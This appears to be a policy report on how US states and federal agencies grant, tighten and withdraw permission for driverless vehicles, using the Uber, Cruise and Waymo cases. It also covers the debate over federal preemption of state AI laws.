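# Withdrawing permission for AI after deployment, and the fight over federal preemption

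## Who may permit a technology, and who may take the permission back

American governments often let the public use a new technology first and decide later whether to restrict it. California did so with driverless cars. In November 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways, one year after Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

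The department could act because Waymo had needed its approval to deploy. California DMV regulations bar manufacturers from deploying autonomous vehicles on public roads until the department has approved an application. Most technologies are released without such approval. Companies could release chatbots and image generators without asking a state because no law forbade it. A permissive rule can therefore be a statute, a governor's order, a permit or the absence of a law, so long as people may use the technology with little or no case-by-case approval. Deployment means use by or on the public in ordinary conditions, as opposed to testing.

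In the United States, the legal power to take back permission for a technology is divided among the federal government, the states and cities. Roads are the clearest example of this division.

### The vehicle and the driver

Authority over cars is divided between the federal government, which regulates the vehicle, and the states, which regulate the driver. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new cars and acts against defects. States license drivers, register vehicles and write the traffic laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* calls this the traditional division, and lists among Congress's unresolved disagreements how far to alter it "as the roles of driver and vehicle merge".

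The two levels of government also have different powers. Smith (2026), in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, told the Senate Commerce Committee that NHTSA can pursue a defect in a car already on the road, while states do most of the regulating of how ordinary cars operate and can order an unsafe vehicle or driver off the road. Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, opposes federal override of state rules on automated driving, but his account of this division is conventional.

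An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least in set conditions. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and an ADS begins at level 3. Below that, a person is still driving, however much the car helps. A level 3 system drives in set conditions, such as slow freeway traffic, and a person must be ready to take over when it signals. A level 4 system also drives in set conditions, such as the streets of one city, but can bring the car to a safe stop without anyone's help. Waymo's taxis are level 4. A level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a competent person could.

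A level 3 car fits the old division fairly well, since the state can still license and fine the person in the driver's seat. A level 4 car does not, because its software is both part of the vehicle, whose quality NHTSA regulates, and the driver, whose conduct the state regulates. A federal standard can require a steering wheel and brake pedals, and a state can impose a human-driver mandate, which requires a person to sit behind them even if the car could drive itself. But a requirement that the software drive well could plausibly fall under either government's authority.

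*Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (Smith, 2026), a letter to three senators after the same hearing, treats the company as the driver. On this view, the company drives through its software and the remote staff who assist its cars. A state might then require something like a driving license for the company, its software or its vehicles. Smith could not tell from the text of a pending House bill whether states would keep that power.

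Federal authority is also spreading into state territory. Smith pointed out to the committee that federal law does not treat a car as defective when its passengers are unbuckled, but that an ADS that sets off with them unbuckled might be defective. In 2026 the federal government and California both dealt with the same weakness, the tendency of Waymo's cars to drive into closed construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo filed a federal recall report on it in June, and that California used its power over the permit in November.

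### Three grades of rollback

Rollback is any withdrawal or narrowing of permission after deployment has begun. It has three grades, which differ in how many operators they reach and how much they leave legal:

- Targeted withdrawal suspends or limits one company's permission while the general rule stands. Cruise, once a competitor of Waymo, lost both its California deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.
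- Tightening puts new conditions on every operator while the technology stays legal. In April 2026 California adopted rules under which a company must log at least 100,000 miles with a light vehicle before driverless commercial service, as lawyers writing for Inside Global Tech explain.
- A ban ends permission for every operator, for the whole technology or for one use of it. In 2024, 22 states passed laws against using AI to generate child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, by the count that Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, cite. Image generators remained legal.

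The grades do not measure how severely a rule affects a company. Cruise lost its whole driverless operation in California through a targeted withdrawal, while the mileage minimum is a small burden for Waymo, which has driven more than 60 million miles in the state since 2023. Tightening of that kind burdens newcomers most.

A rollback can also be temporary. Waymo may return to California's freeways once it satisfies the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. But a rollback has to come from a government. When California issued its order, Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order doesn't apply. That was Waymo's own decision, and it can reverse it at any time.

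Lifting a restriction is the opposite of withdrawing permission, though journalists often call both a rollback. One announcement can include both. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced both stricter oversight of companies already in the state, including robotaxi operators, and the opening of its roads to heavy driverless vehicles. California had previously prohibited driverless big rigs, according to FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. In 2025, Colorado's legislators postponed the start of a broad law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan, which left companies freer than they would otherwise have been. A count of rollbacks that included such cases would record governments as restricting technology when they were loosening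 the rules.

### How a higher government displaces a lower one's law

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. Federal preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state or local law. The hard part is determining when the laws conflict.

Congress sometimes lists in a statute what states may not do, which is called express preemption. Otherwise, a court may find that Congress displaced state law without saying so. This is implied preemption, and it takes several forms. Federal law may cover a field so fully that it leaves states no room to regulate. A company may be unable to obey both laws at once, as it would be if a federal rule required a warning lamp to be red and a state rule required it to be amber. Or the company could obey both, but the state rule would frustrate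 what Congress was trying to achieve. Researchers at Duke University (2021), who sorted the provisions of federal vehicle safety law by type of preemption, note that implied preemption appears only in case law. A state legislator may therefore be unable to tell from the federal statute alone what it rules out.

Preemption also depends on whether a federal rule is a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. If Congress required AI developers to report serious accidents within 72 hours, a state could demand a report within 24 hours only if the federal rule were a floor. A federal law may also have a savings clause, which lists state powers that the law leaves intact. A bill with a strict ceiling and a long savings clause may displace less state law than a bill with neither.

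The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 contains most of these devices, and Smith uses it as the worked example in the letter to the senators. Where a federal standard is in force, a state may have its own standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only if it is identical to the federal one. Where there is no federal standard, that clause does not restrict the state. One savings clause allows state and local governments to set a higher standard for the vehicles they buy for their own use. Another preserves lawsuits, so a manufacturer may be liable for an injury even if its product met every federal standard. Even so, the Supreme Court has found that federal law blocked one such suit but not another.

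Those lawsuits affect who can restrict a technology, because an injured person's right to sue comes mostly from state law. A jury that awards damages can push a company to change a product that no regulator has acted on. Federal preemption can block these lawsuits as well as state regulation.

Smith concludes that further preemption would bring more litigation and less certainty, and lists a dozen questions that the House bill leaves unanswered. Such uncertainty hurts companies too. Companies argue that fifty sets of rules are also costly, and that a national business needs a single set. Critics of state regulation call the differing rules a patchwork.

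A state can preempt its cities' laws, much as Congress can preempt state laws. A city generally has only the powers its state gives it. Some state constitutions protect a measure of home rule, but a legislature can usually reserve a subject for itself and void whatever a city has enacted on it. With driverless cars, cities meet the problems first. Smith told the Senate committee that local officials share maps of schools and news of special events with the companies, and that local emergency crews move the cars that get stuck. They may do this even where the state gives them no say over whether the cars run. Federal law can also preempt city rules, since the 1966 act binds each state and each "political subdivision of a State".

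### A moratorium and a federal standard

A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing rules for a fixed period, with or without a federal rule to replace them. In 2025 members of Congress tried to stop the enforcement of most state AI laws, and the original provision offered no federal replacement. The Senate defeated the attempt in July. In a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Fu and Phillips-Robins compared the attempt with Congress's handling of earlier technologies, from aviation to genetically modified food. They found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without putting a federal rule in its place.

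They also point to a constitutional limit. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it creates a federal scheme that regulates the private parties involved. This may constrain Congress less than it appears to, because the federal scheme can be light. By their account, Congress cut back federal regulation of airlines in 1978 and at the same time barred states from making rules on "rates, routes, or services". In 2016 it responded to a Vermont law on labels for genetically modified food by barring such state laws and enacting a much weaker federal standard.

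Proposals to preempt state AI laws have included more federal regulation in 2026. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that a bipartisan House draft in June combined a federal AI framework with three years of preemption. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and preempt state AI laws.

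Federal floors, ceilings and moratoriums differ in who can still restrict a technology after deployment. Under a federal floor, a state can suspend a company, tighten its rules or ban a use. Under a federal ceiling, a state cannot go beyond the federal rule, but a federal agency with the power to block a product could restrict it instead. Under a moratorium on state rules with no federal rules in their place, a state that discovers a problem must wait for the moratorium to expire or for Congress to pass a law, unless an older statute covers the case.

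### Allow now, restrict later

A respectable argument for permitting a technology early is that complete proof of its safety requires evidence only deployment can supply. Smith writes that directly establishing the safety of an automated driving system takes "literally millions of miles of real-world experience". On this argument, a government should allow the technology, monitor it, and restrict it if it turns out badly.

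The argument works only if governments will restrict a technology after people have started to use it and companies have started to earn money from it, and if the government that sees the harm has the power to respond. Smith says local power to restrict driverless cars works like the steam valve on a boiler, which keeps pressure from building up. Smith would not advise any community to ban the cars, but wants communities to keep the option.

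The case against leaving states and cities the option to withdraw permission is that one of them may use it badly at everyone else's expense. Fu and Phillips-Robins identify three aims that have usually moved Congress to preempt state law: preventing conflicting laws from breaking up a national industry, keeping one state's rule from binding the whole country in practice, and drawing on federal expertise. All three are legitimate, and they think the last is strongest for the development of large AI models. None of them requires permission to be irrevocable, as long as the federal government can revoke it.

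This raises two questions that evidence can help answer. Does "allow now, restrict later if needed" describe what American governments have done with technologies already in use? And what happens to the option of restricting later when the level of government most likely to use it loses that power?

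## How states came to allow driverless vehicles

Nevada passed the first state law on driverless vehicles in 2011. By July 2026, 28 states allowed companies to deploy them for at least some purposes. Some states require a permit, some let companies certify themselves, and some first allowed the vehicles through a governor's order. In some places, companies could operate them because no law forbade it. The form of permission affects who can later withdraw it, how quickly, and what they must show.

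### State laws from 2011 to 2026

In 2011 Nevada authorized autonomous vehicles and required their operators to hold a special driver's license endorsement. According to *Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a briefing for Montana's legislature (Nowakowski and Henneman 2019), a 2013 Nevada law set conditions for the human operator during road tests and required proof of insurance. In 2017 the state let licensed companies carry passengers in fully autonomous vehicles, and in 2021 it exempted such vehicles from certain regulations.

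California passed its own statute in September 2012. By June 2018, 29 states and the District of Columbia had passed legislation, according to NCHRP's *Legal Landscape*, a review from the National Academies' highway research program. Governors in ten states had issued executive orders. Three states (Maine, Washington and Wisconsin) had both, so 36 states had acted in all.

That figure overstates how many states had allowed driverless cars. As Nowakowski and Henneman point out, some laws only defined terms or set up study groups. One 2018 Oregon law created a task force, and another exempted vehicles with linked braking systems from the rule against following too closely. Oregon was one of the 29 states, yet it had no rules on testing or deployment in July 2026. The same was true of Connecticut, Illinois, Indiana, South Carolina and Wisconsin, according to *Highly automated vehicles* (2026),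 a state-by-state table from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

In July 2026, the IIHS table listed 28 states that allowed deployment, eight states and the District of Columbia that allowed only testing, and 14 states with no specific rules. Three of the 28 allowed deployment only in part. Louisiana allows it for commercial vehicles, Michigan for on-demand networks, and Virginia for a pilot program for the trucks that shield road crews from traffic. In April, MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026) counted 26 states with full deployment, close to the 25 in the IIHS table without those three.

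Other counts use different criteria, so a lower number in a later list is not evidence that any state withdrew permission. In October 2024, MultiState's *States Steer Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* found 27 states and the District of Columbia that allowed either testing or operation at levels 4 and 5. In July 2026, Tenley Smith's *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* counted 38 states whose laws address liability coverage for these vehicles.

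Legislatures are still revising these laws. In 2025, lawmakers in 25 states introduced 67 bills on autonomous vehicles, according to Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road* (2025). Arizona, Louisiana, Montana, Nevada and the District of Columbia enacted some of them. Much of the legislation updated definitions, and some set rules on insurance, permits, licensing and road tests.

### Permits: California

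California's 2012 statute included a finding that the state "presently does not prohibit or specifically regulate the operation of autonomous vehicles". Until then, driverless cars were legal there by default. The legislature directed the DMV to write rules, and the rules for testing took effect in September 2014. The DMV's first draft of the deployment rules, in December 2015, required a driver behind the wheel of every vehicle. Commenters objected that this would hold back the technology and deny disabled people its benefits. The next draft, in September 2016, dropped the requirement.

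California grants permission in stages. A company needs one permit to test with a driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy. To carry passengers commercially, it also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues compared ten jurisdictions in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) and judged California's program the most elaborate.

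Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, a report for the District of Columbia's transportation department, set out the draft rules that the DMV published in 2025, before it adopted new rules in April 2026. Under the draft, a company that wants to test must:

- show that it can pay $5 million in damages
- try its vehicles under controlled conditions before taking them onto public roads
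- notify local authorities before testing without a driver, and give the police a plan for dealing with the vehicles.

A company that wants to deploy must also identify the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it can drive itself. The company certifies that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside that domain, and that tests have shown it to be safe on public roads. The DMV reviews the application and, if it is incomplete, tells the company within 30 business days. The company then has up to a year to complete it.

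Companies testing autonomous vehicles must report each collision within ten days. Once a year, they must also report their mileage and their disengagements, which occur when a vehicle leaves autonomous mode. According to Ahsan and colleagues, the CPUC also collects quarterly reports from passenger services.

The draft also explicitly lets the DMV suspend or revoke a testing permit if a driverless vehicle leaves its approved domain, or if the DMV determines that something the company did or failed to do creates an unreasonable risk to the public. The DMV must normally give 15 days' written notice, but may act at once where public safety requires it. The company has 60 days to demand a hearing, and can get its permit back once the DMV verifies that it has corrected the problem. The grounds for suspending or revoking a deployment permit also include misrepresenting a safety function, an open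 federal recall, and a DMV finding that the vehicles perform unsafely.

Pennsylvania's rules for test vehicles require less proof for a suspension. According to Buckley and colleagues, the state may suspend a company after a crash that kills or seriously injures someone if the crash involved one of the company's vehicles or another vehicle with the same driving software. The state does not have to wait for a finding of fault.

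California's system has been slow, but it has allowed driverless cars. Waymo already served San Francisco and Los Angeles when it received final approval to start service in San Diego in August 2026 (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*).

### Self-certification: Texas

Texas took nearly the opposite course in 2017. Under Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to automated motor vehicles*, a vehicle may drive itself on the state's highways, with or without a person aboard, if it meets five conditions. The vehicle must:

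- be capable of obeying traffic law
- carry a recording device
- comply with federal law and federal safety standards
- have a Texas registration and title
- have the same amount of insurance as any other vehicle.

The company decides for itself whether its vehicles meet these conditions. The act does not require it to file safety evidence or wait for approval, and Texas Senate Research Center's *S.B. 2205* (2017) noted that the act gives no agency new authority to make rules. After an accident, a company has the same duties as any driver, and the act requires no other reporting. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2205*, the bill as first introduced, would have made operators keep safety records and send periodic summaries to state and federal transportation agencies, but the final act left this out.

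The act also has no procedure for suspending or revoking permission. The driving system "is considered to be licensed to operate the vehicle" without any office issuing a license, and the act gives no office the power to suspend that license.

Other states ask a little more of companies that certify themselves. According to Ahsan and colleagues, Georgia and North Carolina require the manufacturer to certify that its vehicles comply with federal and state law and can reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, when something fails. Neither state requires a permit or special reports.

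The Texas bill passed the Senate by 31 votes to 0 and the House by 137 to 1. Texas House Research Organization's *Specifying requirements for the operation of autonomous vehicles* (2017) lists General Motors and Waymo representatives among those who testified in favor, and nobody who testified against. Supporters argued that companies needed regulatory certainty and already had a strong incentive to exceed safety standards because they wanted consumers' goodwill. Some opponents thought the bill regulated too much. Others wanted it to require more insurance, because a small company that retrofitted cars might be unable to pay for the damage they caused. None of the arguments in the analysis concerned how Texas would stop a company whose cars proved unsafe.

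Texas kept its 2017 rules for driverless vehicles until September 2025, when a new authorization requirement took effect. Robotaxis now carry passengers in Austin, and driverless trucks haul freight in the state.

### Executive orders: Arizona

Arizona first allowed driverless vehicles without a vote of its legislature. In August 2015, Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to take any steps needed to help companies test and run self-driving cars on Arizona's roads, according to NCHRP. The order set up an oversight committee in the governor's office. It also required a licensed person, authorized by the company, to monitor each vehicle, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*.

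When Uber decided to test autonomous cars in Arizona in December 2016, the state's transportation department announced that "there are no special permits or licensing required", according to a news release quoted by the newspaper publisher Voice Media Group in 2018. By March 2018, 600 autonomous cars were on the state's roads, and Waymo was running some without a driver behind the wheel, according to a news report on the website of the Arizona law firm Rose Law Group.

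That month Ducey issued a second order, which expressly allowed vehicles to operate without a person aboard. A company that wanted to do this had to send the transportation department a written statement that its vehicles met the requirements, including the ability to stop safely if the driving system failed. If a company did not send the statement, the department's director could immediately issue a cease-and-desist letter. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's summary of the order, the state could also suspend or revoke a company's permission for breaking any applicable law.

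In 2021, Arizona's legislature wrote much of the 2018 executive order into a statute, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. This made the arrangement more durable, because one person can quickly change an executive order. The House passed the bill 59 to 0 and the Senate passed it 26 to 1, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*.

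According to Ahsan and colleagues, companies in Arizona now make two filings. They send a written statement to the transportation department, and a plan for dealing with police to both that department and the Department of Public Safety. Neither department issues an approval. Companies must promptly report crashes to the police. If the transportation department finds that a vehicle is probably not in safe mechanical condition, the company must certify that it has corrected the fault. The department can suspend or restrict the vehicle's registration if that certificate is missing or inaccurate, and can order a company to stop if it has not submitted a police plan. These grounds suit missing documents and broken parts, but it is less clear that they cover a vehicle with sound parts and software that drives badly.

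### No specific law: Wyoming and Virginia

Wyoming has no law on automated vehicles. Ahsan and colleagues found that the state encourages operators to notify its transportation department and highway patrol before they arrive, but does not require it. No agency reviews vehicles, companies file no special reports, and the state grants no permission that it could later suspend. There is also no public list of companies operating there, so it is hard to tell whether any are.

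In a state without a driverless-vehicle law, a driverless car that runs a red light is still breaking traffic law. In 2022, an official who managed Virginia's automated vehicle program said the vehicles were "basically just being treated as human drivers" (Ionescu, 2022, *States Have the Power To Regulate Autonomous Vehicles—But Most Don't*).

Some traffic laws make little sense without a driver. *Understanding AV Regulation* (2022), from TPRC, a transportation policy center at the University of Alabama, gave three examples: bans on leaving a vehicle unattended, a driver's duties after an accident, and child seat requirements. If the law makes the driver responsible for buckling in a child, it is unclear who is responsible in a robotaxi. The paper also left open whether automated vehicles are legal in a state that has neither authorized nor prohibited them.

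The absence of laws on driverless vehicles also mattered in states that later wrote rules. California started without any, and Arizona's transportation department used the lack of a law to attract companies, announcing in 2016 that nothing in state law prevented testing.

### Competition for testing and investment

A common explanation for these permissive rules is that states were competing for companies, jobs and investment, and public officials have often said so. When Ducey introduced the 2018 order, he said that Arizona's policies "must adapt to remain competitive in today's economy", Smart Cities Dive reported. Douglas Shinkle of the National Conference of State Legislatures said in 2024 that much of the legislation came from states that "don't want to be left behind" and hoped for jobs, according to Stateline's *Self-driving cars aren't here yet, but states are getting the rules ready*.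 The sponsor of Kentucky's 2024 law argued that the state needed rules because it was a logistics hub.

These statements are good evidence of what officials hoped for, but there is less evidence that permissive rules brought companies in. The clearest case is Uber, which left San Francisco in late 2016 and then deployed test vehicles in Arizona. Yuma News Now's *Governor Ducey Updates Autonomous Vehicle Executive Order* credited the 2015 order with attracting General Motors, Waymo, Uber and Intel, but this was the governor's own account. NCHRP called California's rules the strictest of any state, yet 15 companies still had permission to test there, including Waymo, Ford, Honda and Tesla. A large market and a local technology industry may matter more to a company than light regulation.

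Companies also asked for these laws. Carmakers, mobility providers and technology companies jointly pushed the Texas bill, according to Dealers' Choice, a Texas car dealers' magazine. Lobbying and competition between states could both explain the laws, since a company that can test in several states can tell each of them that it might go elsewhere.

The jobs argument can also be made against allowing driverless vehicles. The Kentucky AFL-CIO, a labor federation, wanted a study of how the vehicles would affect more than 50,000 workers. Governor Andy Beshear vetoed the bill to allow them, saying it had moved too quickly and that the state should have a testing period first. The legislature overrode the veto, which in Kentucky takes only a simple majority.

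Model bills may have helped spread similar wording. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts legislation for states to adopt, completed a model act on automated driving in 2019. It requires a company to declare itself to the state as the "automated driving provider", the legal driver of its vehicles. A state may register only vehicles that have such a provider, and may suspend or revoke the registration if the company or vehicle fails to meet safety or legal standards. Buckley and colleagues found the act influential, but states have adopted its provisions unevenly. A state that adopted the whole act would have a power to revoke that Texas lacked in 2017.

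### State bans on city rules

Many state laws on driverless vehicles also forbid cities from regulating them. The Texas act bars cities, counties and state agencies from imposing "a franchise or other regulation related to the operation" of such vehicles. A franchise is the kind of license cities have traditionally used to control taxi companies. The bill as introduced restricted only cities and other political subdivisions, and legislators added state agencies before passing it.

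Pennsylvania, Washington, Arizona and North Carolina also bar local rules, according to Ahsan and colleagues. Nowakowski and Henneman note that Colorado's 2017 law prohibits local governments from setting different standards for driving systems than for human drivers.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state lawmakers, has one solely for this purpose, the *Driving Automation System Uniformity Act*. It lets only the state regulate vehicles with driving automation and overrides any existing local ordinance that restricts them. The bill applies to every level of automation from 1 to 5, so it also covers cars with a human driver. It blocks only local rules that single out vehicles because they have driving automation, which seems to leave a city free to apply its ordinary parking rules to them. The bill has the same aim as the Texas act, but the wording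 differs, so the two may not share a source.

The argument for these clauses is that one robotaxi trip can cross several city boundaries, and a company could not easily change how its cars drive at each one. RealClearPolicy's *25 States Have Autonomous Vehicle Laws* (2024), an opinion piece, likewise praised the similarity of state statutes because it helps to avoid a patchwork. But cities have to deal with blocked streets and delayed fire engines under rules they did not write.

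California cities have very little authority over driverless cars. In September 2026, a few weeks after Waymo received its final approval, San Diego's city council unanimously passed a resolution urging state leaders to let cities decide whether and how the cars may operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). Driverless taxis had recently made headlines for getting in the way of first responders (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026). The resolution did not change the law.

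*Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reported that local transportation officials again called for greater local control in November, after the DMV barred Waymo from the freeways and an incident occurred at a San Diego trolley station. The officials wanted power of their own, even though the state had just shown that it would act.

### What each form means for withdrawal

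The forms differ most in whether anyone short of the legislature can act.

| Form of permission | Who can withdraw it | How quickly | On what showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit (California, 2025 draft rules) | The DMV, and the CPUC for passenger service | After 15 days' notice for testing permits, or at once where safety requires | Unreasonable risk, driving outside approved conditions, misrepresentation or an open recall |
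| Self-certification (Texas, 2017 act) | The legislature | Usually at its next regular session, held every two years | None specified; a majority must agree on a new law |
| Executive order (Arizona, 2018) | The transportation department, or the governor by a new order | At once | A missing statement or a violation of law; none for a new order |
| No specific law (Wyoming) | The legislature, and possibly cities | As long as a new law or ordinance takes | None specified |

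A permit system lets a state withdraw permission from a single company. California's DMV can act against one company and use that company's own reports as evidence. Texas had no comparable power under the 2017 act. Police could enforce traffic law against the owner of a driving system, and NHTSA could pursue a defect, but the state would have had to pass a new law to restrict an unsafe company. Without company filings, legislators would have had to rely on police records, federal crash data and news reports.

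Arizona's governor could quickly loosen or tighten permission by executive order. Ducey opened the roads to driverless vehicles in 2015 and rewrote the terms in 2018 without waiting for the legislature. Since the 2021 statute, a governor has needed the legislature's agreement to change the terms it contains, but the transportation department can still act against a company.

Cities can have more power to regulate driverless cars when state law is silent than when a statute permits the cars. Wyoming has no such statute, and its local governments may draft their own ordinances. Under Texas's 2017 act, if driverless cars kept blocking a city's fire engines, the city could complain to the company, to NHTSA or to the legislature, but it could not restrict the cars itself.

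## How regulators withdraw one company's permission

Officials in Arizona and California could act against a single company without the legislature, and both states have done so. Arizona stopped Uber in 2018. California stopped Cruise in 2023 and took Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways in 2026.

### The procedure in California

California has the more detailed procedure. A deployment permit there lasts until the company surrenders it or the DMV suspends or revokes it.

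From 2018 until April 2026, the California DMV's only penalties were suspension and revocation, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing. The rules that the department adopted that month added a milder penalty, the operational restriction. According to the text of the rules, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can, for example, reduce the number of cars a company operates, limit the area, hours, types of road or weather in which they run, or require the company to put a person back in the car.

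The DMV can withdraw a deployment permit by a slow route or a fast one. On the slow route, it gives the permit holder 30 days' written notice. A company that asks for a hearing within ten days gets one before the order takes effect, and if the DMV has not decided by then, it must postpone the order. The grounds include breaking the rules, ignoring a request for information, giving the DMV misleading information in any submission, and posing an unreasonable risk of accident or injury.

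On the fast route, the order takes effect at once. The DMV may use this route if a company has misrepresented safety information, if its vehicles have an open federal recall for a fault in the driving system, or if the vehicles pose an "imminent hazard". The company has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. At a hearing on a suspension, the company must show why the suspension should not continue.

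The new rules may have made emergency action harder in one respect. The earlier version, reproduced in the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, let the DMV suspend a deployment permit immediately if it determined from the vehicles' performance that they were "not safe for the public's operation". The 2026 text replaces this with the imminent hazard test, which seems to require a more urgent danger. If a risk is unreasonable but not imminent, the DMV now gives 30 days' notice.

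To end a restriction, a company sends the DMV data on how it has fixed the problem. Once satisfied, the department must lift the restriction.

Before the Waymo order, the DMV rarely used these powers. The June 2026 California State Assembly paper lists action against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai, since the state first authorized driverless vehicles. Companies had reported 1,352 crashes in California to NHTSA since 2021. Comparing the two numbers makes the DMV look more lenient than it was, because most injuries nationwide were minor and human drivers cause many of the collisions.

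### Uber in Arizona, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The next day, Uber stopped testing in every city.

On March 26, eight days after the crash, Governor Ducey wrote to Uber's chief executive that he had directed the state's transportation department to suspend the company's ability to test and operate autonomous vehicles on Arizona's public roads. Ducey called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to meet his expectation that companies put public safety first, and called the video of it disturbing, but he did not accuse Uber of hiding anything.

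The legal basis for suspending Uber was weak. Arizona required no permit for testing, so the state had none to revoke. Ducey's executive order, signed earlier that month, let the state suspend a company for breaking the law, but he cited no law in his letter that Uber had broken. He relied instead on his authority over a state department. No court had to decide whether that was enough, because Uber had already stopped testing and did not contest the suspension.

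The letter gave no end date or conditions for return. Uber closed its Arizona program in May and laid off about 300 people there, so the state never had to say what Uber would need to do to return. Uber also let its California testing permit lapse at the end of March. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, and two years later it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer.

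The general permission under Ducey's executive order stayed in force. Waymo began a paid service in the Phoenix suburbs in December 2018, and the legislature wrote much of the order into statute in 2021.

In November 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not regulate companies, found that the operator had been looking at a phone and that Uber's safety procedures were inadequate. The board also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor. Suspending Uber did not fix this, because the state's other test fleets continued under the same light supervision.

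### Cruise in California, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was already in trouble with regulators before its worst crash. In August 2023, the CPUC let the company charge for rides at all hours in San Francisco. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV did not want to take Cruise off the road, but its rules allowed no milder action. It negotiated with Cruise instead, and the company agreed to halve its fleet.

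On October 2, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The software did not recognize that she was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Pulling out of traffic after a collision is normally the safe thing to do, and California's rules require companies to describe how their vehicles will do it.

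Cruise met with the DMV the next day and played a video of the crash. According to the department, the footage it saw ended with the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and received the complete video on October 13. Twenty-two days after the crash, on October 24, it suspended Cruise's permits, effective immediately.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, but Cruise could still test with a person behind the wheel. The DMV cited the performance of the vehicles and the misrepresentation of safety information, either of which was enough for an immediate suspension under the deployment rules then in force. It also relied on the testing rules in the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit*, which required it to act at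 once if a company's practices made that necessary for safety.

Cruise disputed the account of the meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to show regulators the whole video, and that poor internet connections had interfered in some meetings. But the firm also found that the employees had chosen to rely on the video instead of describing what happened. Even in the version most favorable to Cruise, the company knew about the dragging and did not point it out.

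Two days after the order, Cruise paused its driverless cars in every other city. Its chief executive resigned in November. The DMV told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement, but the company never regained its driverless permits. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business and turned to driver assistance for personal cars.

The federal penalties came later, were small by comparison, and concerned Cruise's reporting rather than its car's driving. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of crash reports. In November, it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, which Smith cites in his letter to the senators.

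The general rule stood, and Waymo kept its permits and expanded. But the suspension prompted questions about whether the state's rules were adequate. The California State Assembly paper notes that the penalties added in 2026 mirror the fleet cut the DMV negotiated with Cruise in August 2023.

### Waymo on California's freeways, 2026

Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix on November 12, 2025. Waymo later added Miami and Austin.

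On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. The company paused freeway rides nationwide that month. In June it filed a federal recall report covering nearly 4,000 robotaxis. The report described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, according to Potter. Freeway rides resumed on July 29 (Holt 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*), after Waymo said it had updated its software.

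In August the CPUC allowed Waymo to expand its service across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Less than three months later, another California agency narrowed Waymo's permission.

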